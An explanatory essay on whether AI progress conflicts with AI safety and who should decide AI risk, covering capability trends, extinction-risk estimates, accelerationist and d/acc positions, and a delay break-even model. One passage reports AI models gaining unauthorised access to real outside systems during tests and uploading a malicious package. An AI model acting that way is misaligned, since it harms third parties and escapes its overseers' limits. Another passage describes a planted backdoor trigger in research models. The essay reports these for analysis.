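# AI Progress, AI Safety and Who Should Decide: Whether the Two Aims Conflict, and the Case for Democratic Control of AI Risk

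## What is meant by AI progress, AI safety and a democratic decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, translating, programming or reading a medical scan. Most of the current debate about AI concerns large language models. Developers train these models on a very large body of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A trained model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through long tasks with little supervision is called an agent. The few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers.

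Most people want AI companies to improve their technology and to keep it from doing serious harm. Public debate often divides people by which of these aims they seem to care about more. The underlying questions are whether the aims conflict, so that more of one means less of the other, and who should decide which risks to take. That could be a small group of developers, experts and officials, or the public that will live with the results. People on all sides answer these questions with the same few words but mean different things by them, especially by "progress".

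### Capability, benefit and release

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone gains from it. Beneficial progress means gains that reach people, such as a treatment, a piece of knowledge or a higher income. Capability can rise a long way before much benefit follows, because other steps lie between the two. In medicine, for example, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, but notes that a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants stricter rules for AI models and faster approval for the drugs they help to find, which treats capability and benefit as separate things.

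There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The speed at which companies release products is another separate matter. A developer can train a model and keep it in-house, or open it only to selected customers. Holding back a release delays any good the model would have done for its users, but capability can keep growing inside the company. A model can also do damage before release, while its developer is still testing it. When someone objects that a rule would "slow AI", they could mean that it would slow capability, benefit or release, and a rule that slows one may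 not slow the others.

### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then worked out each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model's chance of success falls to one half.

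To calculate it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation fits a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task which takes a human expert the time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is *h*: put *t* equal to *h*, and *p* comes out at one half.

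People often misread the number. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the model is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. The model's odds of success also vary among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

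Bloom and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks to its set, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon grows about tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with a little over threefold at the older one.

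The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. All the growth since March 2025 has been above thirty minutes, so Fithian's correction does not explain it.

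A bigger worry is which kinds of task the trend covers. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a computer can score code or a mathematical proof far more easily than a choice of research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reported a speed-up on three of four measures, and those three give heavy weight to programming and mathematics. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But Faisal notes that the best model reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. He adds that METR had few such tasks, and that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

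Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that people extrapolate from METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI recorded and 41 times longer than Google's. Some gap was to be expected, because METR itself warns that its tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that its horizons resemble what a new hire could do without knowing the project. But a gap this large is a good reason not to equate a week-long task in METR's set with a week of an employee's work.

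In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR discloses this at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

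### Catastrophic risk and superintelligence

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity, including extinction. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and the systems that produced the uneven results above are not superintelligent. The fear is that people could not correct or stop a superintelligent system if its goals differed from theirs. Alignment is the attempt to prevent that difference by getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend.

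However, AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. Amodei thinks governments should have models tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen and still be mediocre at most other things. Doubts about whether superintelligence is near, or possible at all, are therefore reasons to dismiss only part of the risk.

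Some of the people who build these systems think the danger is very high. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed him. In a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

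Shendruk objects that no data support the 10%. Daniel Castro makes the same objection at more length in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He points out that there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and that extinction would take a long chain of events. An AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection, and overcome every remaining obstacle. The figure expresses how worried one well-placed person is, and Castro is right that it is not a measurement. But the lack of data counts against a confident 0.1% as much as against 10%, and it doesn't settle how much caution such an uncertain danger deserves.

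Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates what worries these researchers. It describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The company did not discover one of the cases, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

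These cases fall far short of extinction. The models were running without the safeguards that released versions have, and they had been misinformed about where they were. The cases are still relevant to two links in Castro's chain, because systems acted outside the limits their developer intended and, in at least one case, the developer took months to notice.

### Four levels of safety measure

A safety measure is anything done to lower the chance or size of harm from AI. The term is so broad that general claims about the burden of safety measures are hard to assess without knowing who has to act.

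Some safety measures change the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or adding filters that block them. Others are company practices, such as testing before release, monitoring, and protecting against theft or leaks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that year's break-ins partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The break-ins therefore called for both kinds of measure, since correcting the network settings would not make the models less reckless, and retraining them would not prevent another wrong setting.

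The next level above the single company is the industry agreement, in which several developers accept the same limit so that none loses ground by accepting it alone. Leading developers' 2026 calls to slow frontier development belong at this level. The last level is law, the only one that binds developers who do not want to take part. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are transparency laws. Amodei describes this approach as requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He now wants to go further by requiring outside bodies to test models above a certain amount of computing power and by giving the government power to block a release.

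The same act can belong to any of the last three levels. A company may test for biological dangers because it chooses to, because it has promised its rivals, or because a law requires it. The test may cost the same in all three cases, but the company can drop a voluntary test whenever it likes.

### Why one answer does not settle the other

A democratic decision is, roughly, one that the people who must live with it can effectively control. They may do so by voting, through representatives they can remove, or through a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot who study a question and make recommendations. If a company consults the public and then does as it likes, the public does not have effective control. When a few developers, experts or officials decide without such control, the decision is an elite one, even if it is wise or well meant.

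Even if AI progress does not conflict with the safety measures now available, someone still has to adopt those measures, and they will not remove all of the danger. Whoever goes ahead with developing AI exposes other people to the remaining danger, and those people can fairly ask who permitted it.

Suppose the aims do conflict, and researchers could state exactly how many months new medicines would be delayed and how much the chance of catastrophe would fall in return. People would still have to judge whether the lower risk justified the delay. Amodei's proposal would let a government block a model that presents "unacceptable risks". Outside testers can estimate the size of a risk, but whether it is acceptable also depends on what people value and whose judgement counts.

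Settling who decides does not answer the question about conflict either. Even if a vote makes a policy legitimate, it cannot make a safety test cheaper or bring a drug to patients sooner. A public that wrongly believed a rule had no drawbacks could legitimately choose it and be worse off. People can combine any answer to one question with any answer to the other. Someone might accept all of Castro's case that AI can become safer without slowing down and still want the public to have the power to stop it. Someone else might think the conflict is severe and, for that reason, trust only experts to handle it.

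The answers do affect each other in one respect, because who has the final say matters more when safety requires greater sacrifices. If it required none, a developer, a regulator and a citizens' assembly would probably choose much the same measures. The greater the sacrifices, the more their choices are likely to differ, because a company with investors to satisfy, a patient waiting for a treatment and a healthy person with little to gain would not accept the same risk for the same reward.

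## Whether progress and safety are opposed: the argument taken apart

How much people must sacrifice for safety depends on how far it conflicts with progress, and people arguing in public often assume that the two conflict. Debates about AI safety "often cleave into two sides", according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). One side wants to pause or heavily restrict development, and the other opposes limits on innovation. The split remained three years later. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) describes a September when safety fears took over public discussion of AI while President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

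People often reply that the choice between progress and safety is a false one. They mean several different things by this, some much easier to defend than others.

### Having both is not the same as having both for free

A false binary is a choice presented as either-or when people could take both options, or a different one. A single counterexample refutes it. For example, one model that is fairly capable and fairly safe disproves the claim that AI can be capable or safe but never both.

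In a trade-off, more of one good means less of another, usually by degrees. Showing that we can have both progress and safety therefore doesn't show that there is no trade-off between them. A household can both save and spend, but the more it saves, the less it can spend.

Suppose a developer can build its next model in five ways. The figures are invented. Capability is a score, and risk is the chance of a serious accident within a year.

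| What the developer does | Capability | Risk | Capability lost per percentage point of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model as it is | 100 | 10% | – |
| Corrects a faulty setting | 100 | 6% | 0 |
| Also adds filters | 95 | 4% | 2.5 |
| Also removes some dangerous skills | 85 | 3% | 10 |
| Also limits the model to narrow tasks | 60 | 2.5% | 50 |

The first step reduces risk without sacrificing any capability, so nobody who cares at all about the risk has a reason to leave the setting uncorrected. After that, each reduction in risk sacrifices more capability than the last. Economists would say the developer has reached the frontier, where more safety means less capability and vice versa.

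Where the developer should stop depends on how much capability a lower risk is worth. One simple way to score the options is

$$V = C - \lambda R$$

where *C* is capability, *R* is the risk in percentage points, and *λ* is the number of capability points that the person deciding would give up to remove one percentage point of risk. Someone with a *λ* of 1 corrects the setting and stops there. At 5, the filters are worth adding, and at 20 it is worth removing the dangerous skills too. All three people have rejected the false binary, and they still disagree about what to build.

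The example also suggests why the two sides misunderstand each other. People who look only at the first step will think safety requires no sacrifice, while those who look only at the last will think it requires a ruinous one.

### The accelerationist case

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He argues that AI can prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and that people will die if slower development delays or blocks such uses. He calls this "a form of murder". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. If so, a delay mostly hurts the public rather than the companies.

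Andreessen is right that a delay can have victims even though nobody can name them. Standing still has its own dangers. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power, which unintentionally increased the use of coal because demand for electricity kept growing. But the post concludes that the choice is a "risk-risk tradeoff", in which either course could prove more dangerous. Andreessen counts only the deaths caused by going too slowly. If a hastily built system helped someone start a pandemic, the people who rushed it would, by his own reasoning, be responsible for those deaths. He also assumes that faster development leads directly to saved lives, although a new drug still has to get through years of trials.

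Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology creates, so in his view progress makes people safe and nobody has to choose between the two. He objects to deliberate caution. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology, and he counts as an enemy the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. As evidence, he cites successes such as vaccines against pandemics and the Green Revolution against starvation. In each case people survived the problem long enough to solve it, so these successes tell us little about a danger that might leave nobody alive to solve it.

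US Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that the companies asking most insistently for safety rules are often those that already dominate the market, and that governments should ask whom such rules benefit.

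That last point is a good reason to look closely at any particular rule, but it doesn't show that the rule fails to reduce risk, because the same rule can protect both the public and a large company's market share. Hodges (2025) reports in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that Vance also acknowledged that his position did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

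Many people on the other side don't fit the binary either. Some want a permanent ban on superintelligence, but the plan described in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, under an international deal between the major powers. Its supporters expect companies to keep building more capable systems, only more slowly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed and how much danger each speed brings.

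### Three claims behind one slogan

People who call the choice between progress and safety a false binary may mean that progress includes safety by definition, that safety causes progress, or that safety slows progress only a little. Each claim needs its own argument, because evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

**Safety is part of what progress means.** On this argument, progress means that people's lives get better, so protecting them from injury, disease and disaster is a form of progress. A more capable system that puts people in greater danger is at best a mixed gain. Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, defends this view in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. Early X-ray machines had no shielding, and many of the technicians who ran them lost hands to radiation damage. The first cars had no seat belts. Crawford regards the invention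 of such protections as part of each technology's progress.

He is right about that, but defining progress to include safety doesn't remove the trade-offs between safety and other goals. A government that counts health, wealth and safety as progress must still decide how much to spend on each. In the example above, someone who accepts Crawford's definition can call the filters progress, but adding them still lowers capability by five points, so one kind of progress conflicts with another.

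Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) face a sharper form of this problem in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. They call the opposition between regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy", but they use "innovation" to mean only responsible innovation. By that definition, a rule that stops irresponsible innovation cannot count as slowing innovation, even if it reduces the supply of new products. The definition therefore doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether a rule will delay a treatment.

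**Safety causes progress.** This is a claim about the world, so evidence can bear on it. The argument has three premises:

1. People and institutions hold back from using a technology that they can't trust with anything important.
2. Safety measures make the technology more trustworthy and prevent accidents that would turn the public against it.
3. Wider use brings more of the benefits.

If all three hold, AI with safety measures will do people more good than AI without them. The first premise has some support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite safety problems as a major reason AI has spread slowly in high-stakes fields, with a sepsis prediction tool as one example. Eguiluz and colleagues appeal to aviation. Someone boarding a flight in the United States or Canada in 1959 had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash.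 In the United States and Europe, the chance is now about 1 in 29 million. Flying became much safer while the rules became stricter, but these figures don't separate the effect of the rules from that of better engines and navigation, or show whether aviation would have developed faster under looser rules.

The second premise is the weakest for catastrophic risk. Customers reward safety they can see. A hospital will notice when a tool keeps raising false alarms, but not when one model is slightly less likely than another to help a stranger make a pathogen. Most of the people the pathogen would kill are also not the developer's customers. Trust therefore gives developers the least reason to adopt the measures that do most to prevent catastrophe.

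Safety measures can also go too far. Crawford himself thinks that concern for safety has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments. Some safety measures, up to a point, bring more benefit than they prevent, but whether they do is a separate question for each measure.

**Safety requires little sacrifice.** The argument is that developers can adopt existing measures to lower the risk without giving up much, because each takes only a small share of their money, time or performance. The measures that Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation wants from companies and governments don't require anyone to stop building. They include testing for dangerous capabilities, containing and monitoring models better, strengthening cybersecurity, and studying alignment and interpretability (trying to work out what is happening inside a model).

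Safety measures that barely slow progress may still leave a large risk. In the example, the developer can reduce the risk from 10% to 6% without slowing progress, but that will not satisfy someone who finds 6% intolerable. The argument therefore needs the further premise that such measures reduce the danger enough. Castro can supply it, because he thinks the evidence for an extinction risk is too thin to justify slowing down. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% will not accept it. They may agree with Castro about how much each measure on his list would slow progress and still think the list is far too short.

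### Writers who reject both camps

Crawford calls his own position solutionism. He thinks pessimists exaggerate the danger and demand that progress slow or stop, while optimists dismiss the danger and neglect safety. A solutionist looks for risks and works out how to remove them while development continues. Crawford notes that in the past engineers usually learned to make a technology safe after it had killed people. He considers it an improvement that societies now test drugs and buildings beforehand.

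He also makes a political argument to technology enthusiasts. People are already worried about AI, so if nobody offers a plan that lets development continue, governments will adopt one that does not. He fears something like what happened to nuclear power, where approvals stalled for decades, and prefers the American approach to self-driving cars, which companies have introduced gradually, with a lot of testing.

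Solutionism works well when someone can find the solution in time. Crawford says that the purpose of identifying risks should not be to slow or stop progress, but this rules out one possible solution before anyone has looked at the problem. If researchers found that making a certain kind of system safe would take five years longer than building it, a solutionist would have to choose between waiting and going ahead without the solution, and Crawford's essay gives little help with that choice.

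Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the usual labels misdescribe the people involved, since many advocates of AI safety love technology and are comfortable with risky bets. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) instead borrows a contrast from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. The contrast is between a world of constant experiment, competition and correction (dynamism) and one that is regulated and engineered for stability and control (stasis).

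Toner considers several safety proposals stasist, including the hope that only one or a few projects will build the most advanced AI, and the 2023 push to license the training of frontier models. But she thinks advanced AI could also destroy dynamism if it took control itself or helped a few people take and keep power. Measures such as transparency rules, whistleblower protections and outside audits suit a dynamist better because they help many people notice mistakes and respond to them.

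This explains why someone can take the dangers seriously and still oppose a particular remedy. It is less useful against a danger that only central control could prevent. Toner discusses Nick Bostrom's idea of a "black ball", an invention that would by default destroy civilisation, and the worldwide surveillance he suggests might be necessary to stop one. She answers that humanity is probably doomed anyway if such inventions exist, and that many dangers are less clear-cut and depend on how society handles them. That may well be true, but it is a guess about which dangers exist, and a dynamist and a stasist would guess differently.

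Castro also argues that greater capability can itself improve safety. A more capable model could do more harm, but it might also be better at following constraints and recognising dangerous actions, and it could help researchers find security flaws and test safeguards. Limiting capability would therefore also limit the supply of protective tools, which is a real drawback of slowing down. The argument is sound, but it shows only that capability can help. A model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so the result depends on who uses it first and how quickly defenders can fix the flaws.

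Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, replace the line between two camps with a chart. Its two axes are how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations. Many heads of AI companies take AI's power seriously but expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that picture, so they concentrate on slowing capability. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit AI to whatever fits them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously.

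Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One group predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and another replies only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing can be made faster and more efficient, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. Such a reform could help patients more without any increase in AI capability, so in this case there is little need to choose between progress and safety.

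Bottlenecks give less protection against harm than this example might suggest. A new drug helps nobody until regulators, doctors and hospitals accept it, but a cyberattack needs no one's acceptance, and the Claude models that broke into outside systems did so during testing. The authors propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. This is a sensible answer to harms from which a society can recover.

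### Differential development and d/acc

Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government could do this by funding better vaccines and secure software without changing the pace of anything else. Both camps tend to discuss AI development as one thing that can only go faster or slower, which leaves out this option.

The best-known version of the idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In late 2023 he published a 10,000-word reply to Andreessen's manifesto (Fortune, 2023) and named his position d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In a passage quoted by Unchained, he complains that both sides of the AI debate keep proposing to give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that the group will use it wisely.

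Buterin (2025) returned to the idea a year later in *d/acc*, with two tests for a technology. The technology should help people defend themselves more than it helps them do harm, and it should spread power instead of concentrating it. Buterin's examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. Clean air is an especially clear case because a filter protects people from many germs at once and is hard to turn into a weapon.

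Most technologies are harder to sort. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Even alignment research, which looks harmless, could contribute to enormous damage, because a perfectly obedient and extremely powerful AI could serve a dictator or a doomsday cult. Nielsen sees the basic danger as the amount of power that such a system would have, or would give to whoever controlled it.

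Nielsen agrees that the order of inventions matters. A nuclear missile, for example, poses a different kind of threat if an effective missile shield already exists. But he also considers the possibility of cheap, simple methods of mass destruction that no other technology could counter. He thinks someone could plausibly create self-replicating machines of this kind one day. The only protection would then be to suppress the research that leads to them. Differential development therefore works only if a defence is possible and people can recognise it in advance and build it before they need it.

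Somebody also has to choose which technologies to favour. Toner calls differential development a good bet but admits that she can't easily match it to Postrel's rules for a dynamic society. The two are hard to match because a central authority usually makes such choices.

Buterin would supplement acceleration with other measures against the danger from superintelligent AI. He would first make companies legally liable for harm and, if that proved too weak, he would favour a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. According to Bitcoinist, the most powerful AI machines would contain chips that need a fresh set of signatures every week from several international bodies. By withholding them, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Requiring several signatures spreads the power a little, but a few institutions could still halt most of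 the industry. Buterin may be right that the world needs such a fallback, but it would sacrifice a great deal of progress for safety. In an emergency, supporters of d/acc would face the same trade-off that the two camps argue about.

### Research that serves both aims

Safety research is a hard case for differential development because it often makes AI more useful too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training then steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, helped develop the method. It made language models less likely to produce abusive or dangerous text, and also far better at doing what users asked. That improvement helped turn them into popular products and drew more money into building more capable models.

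*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this kind of overlap deliberately. Any company that released a frontier model would have to publish a much smaller version within one to three months, trained on the same data and on the large model's outputs. The small model would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Outside researchers could study it freely and apply their findings to the large one. The paper estimates the direct cost of a small model with 8 billion parameters at about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

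The proposal depends on whether findings from small models hold for large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, researchers planted a back door in a model with half a billion parameters, so that a hidden trigger set off harmful behaviour. Adjusting the model's internal activity almost completely stopped the trigger from working. The researchers then translated the adjustment for two larger models, where the trigger had worked nearly every time, and its success rate fell below 5%. This is encouraging, but the larger models had only 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and another experiment went no higher than 8 billion. Frontier models are far larger, and a back door that researchers planted is easier to look for than a fault nobody knows about.

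Upadhyay and colleagues argue that a deeper understanding of models moves the whole frontier outward, so that developers can have more safety and more innovation. In the earlier example, a better filter might bring the risk down to 4% while capability stays at 100. The developer could accept the lower risk, which would make the public safer. But it could also decide that 6% had been acceptable all along, and use the filter to release a model with a capability of 110 that it would previously have thought too dangerous. The risk to the public would then stay at 6%. Competition can push developers towards this second choice.

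A supporter of differential development therefore has to ask how a piece of research changes the risk people face once developers have responded to it. A tool that only detects break-ins will usually lower that risk. A general theory of how models work is harder to judge, because it could help people both control models and build stronger ones. Upadhyay and colleagues count faster AI progress through open release among the benefits of their plan. Andreessen would agree, but someone who shares Hubinger's fears would first want evidence that the plan's safety gains outweigh the danger added by faster progress.

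## What delay costs and what it buys

If AI progress and safety conflict anywhere, they conflict over delay. Correcting a faulty setting makes a model safer without keeping anything from the people it could help. But if AI would lead to a cure, delaying it for a year means that some patients die who would have lived, and that people who would have escaped poverty stay poor for longer. In return, researchers get another year to work on safety, which may reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

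The possible losses and gains from delaying AI are both large. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Even very capable AI would not prevent all of these deaths, so 62 million is an upper limit on the lives that could be lost through a year's delay. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, about 80 million of the eight billion people now alive.

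### A break-even rule for one year's wait

Suppose a woman can expect to live another *H* years. If developers launch a powerful AI system today, it kills everyone at once with probability *p*, and otherwise she gets *H* good years. If they wait a year, she first spends a year in today's world, which is worth a fraction *q* of a good year. She then faces a lower risk, *p* − *d*, with *H* − 1 years left. Waiting is better for her if

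$$q + (1 - p + d)(H - 1) > (1 - p)H$$

which simplifies to

$$d > \frac{1 - p - q}{H - 1}$$

Suppose a person has 40 years left and a 10% risk of losing them all to AI, and a year spent waiting is worth half a good year. Waiting one year replaces a 90% chance of a good year with the certainty of half a good year, so she loses 0.4 of a good year on average. Each percentage point of risk removed gives her back 0.39 of a year, because she has 39 years left after the wait. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by slightly more than one percentage point, from 10% to about 9%.

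| Case | *p* | *H* | *q* | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 40 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Few years left | 10% | 10 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Life today is nearly as good | 10% | 40 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Life today is very bad | 10% | 40 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Lower risk | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Higher risk | 40% | 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

An old or very sick person needs a much bigger safety gain to justify the wait than a young and comfortable one. The size of the initial risk matters even more than the table suggests, because waiting can't remove more risk than there is. With *H* at 40 and *q* at 0.5, a one-year wait isn't worthwhile if the risk is below 1.25%, even if it removes the danger completely. At 50% or more, waiting is at least as good as launching even if safety does not improve at all. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about a pause because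 one puts the risk at 0.5% and the other at 10%.

The rule assumes that the woman survives the waiting year, that only her own life counts, and that somebody knows how much safer the year will make the system. Economists and philosophers have built models that drop these assumptions, and the answer changes a lot.

### People alive now and people not yet born

Bostrom has reached nearly opposite conclusions about haste, depending on which people he counts. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counts the people who could live around other stars. On his most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling our part of the universe loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point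 would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The break-even rule also applies if *H* is a billion years of human history instead of 40 years of one life. A year's wait is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even one part in a billion.

This depends on humanity having a very long future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high have less reason to think that reducing it is astronomically important. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction in every century, for instance, its expected future would be about 10,000 years. Thorstad's argument is a serious objection to the claim that preventing extinction outweighs every other good cause. It matters less for a one-year delay, because with *H* at 10,000 the delay would still need to cut risk by only 0.004 percentage points.

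The 2026 paper counts only people who already exist. Bostrom compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation, and when. He assumes an average of 40 remaining years without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it now instead of never would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below

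$$1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

This number compares launching now with never launching, so it isn't an argument against launching later. It also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give 33%.

To find the best date, Bostrom lets the risk start at *p*₀ and shrink at a steady rate *r* as safety research advances. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The best wait, in years, is

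$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the expression in the large brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 20%, the formula recommends launching at once if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting achieves so little. If research removes 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. At 50% a year it is about two and a half years, but at 90% it falls to 15 months, since the work is soon done. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and research makes steady but not rapid progress.

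Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. A more technical objection is that Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people die during a short wait. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, or 62 million deaths a year, because most people alive are not yet old. If the initial risk is 10% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best choice under Bostrom's death rate is to launch immediately. Under the actual rate, it is to wait nearly five years, or somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of people now alive. For moderate risks, then, much of the model's case for launching early comes from a simplification.

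Bostrom himself tests other assumptions. Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, usually favours a longer wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that success would add. But if life after success would be far better than life now, discounting favours an earlier launch, since an impatient person wants the better life soon. People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it, and someone that cautious should wait longer.

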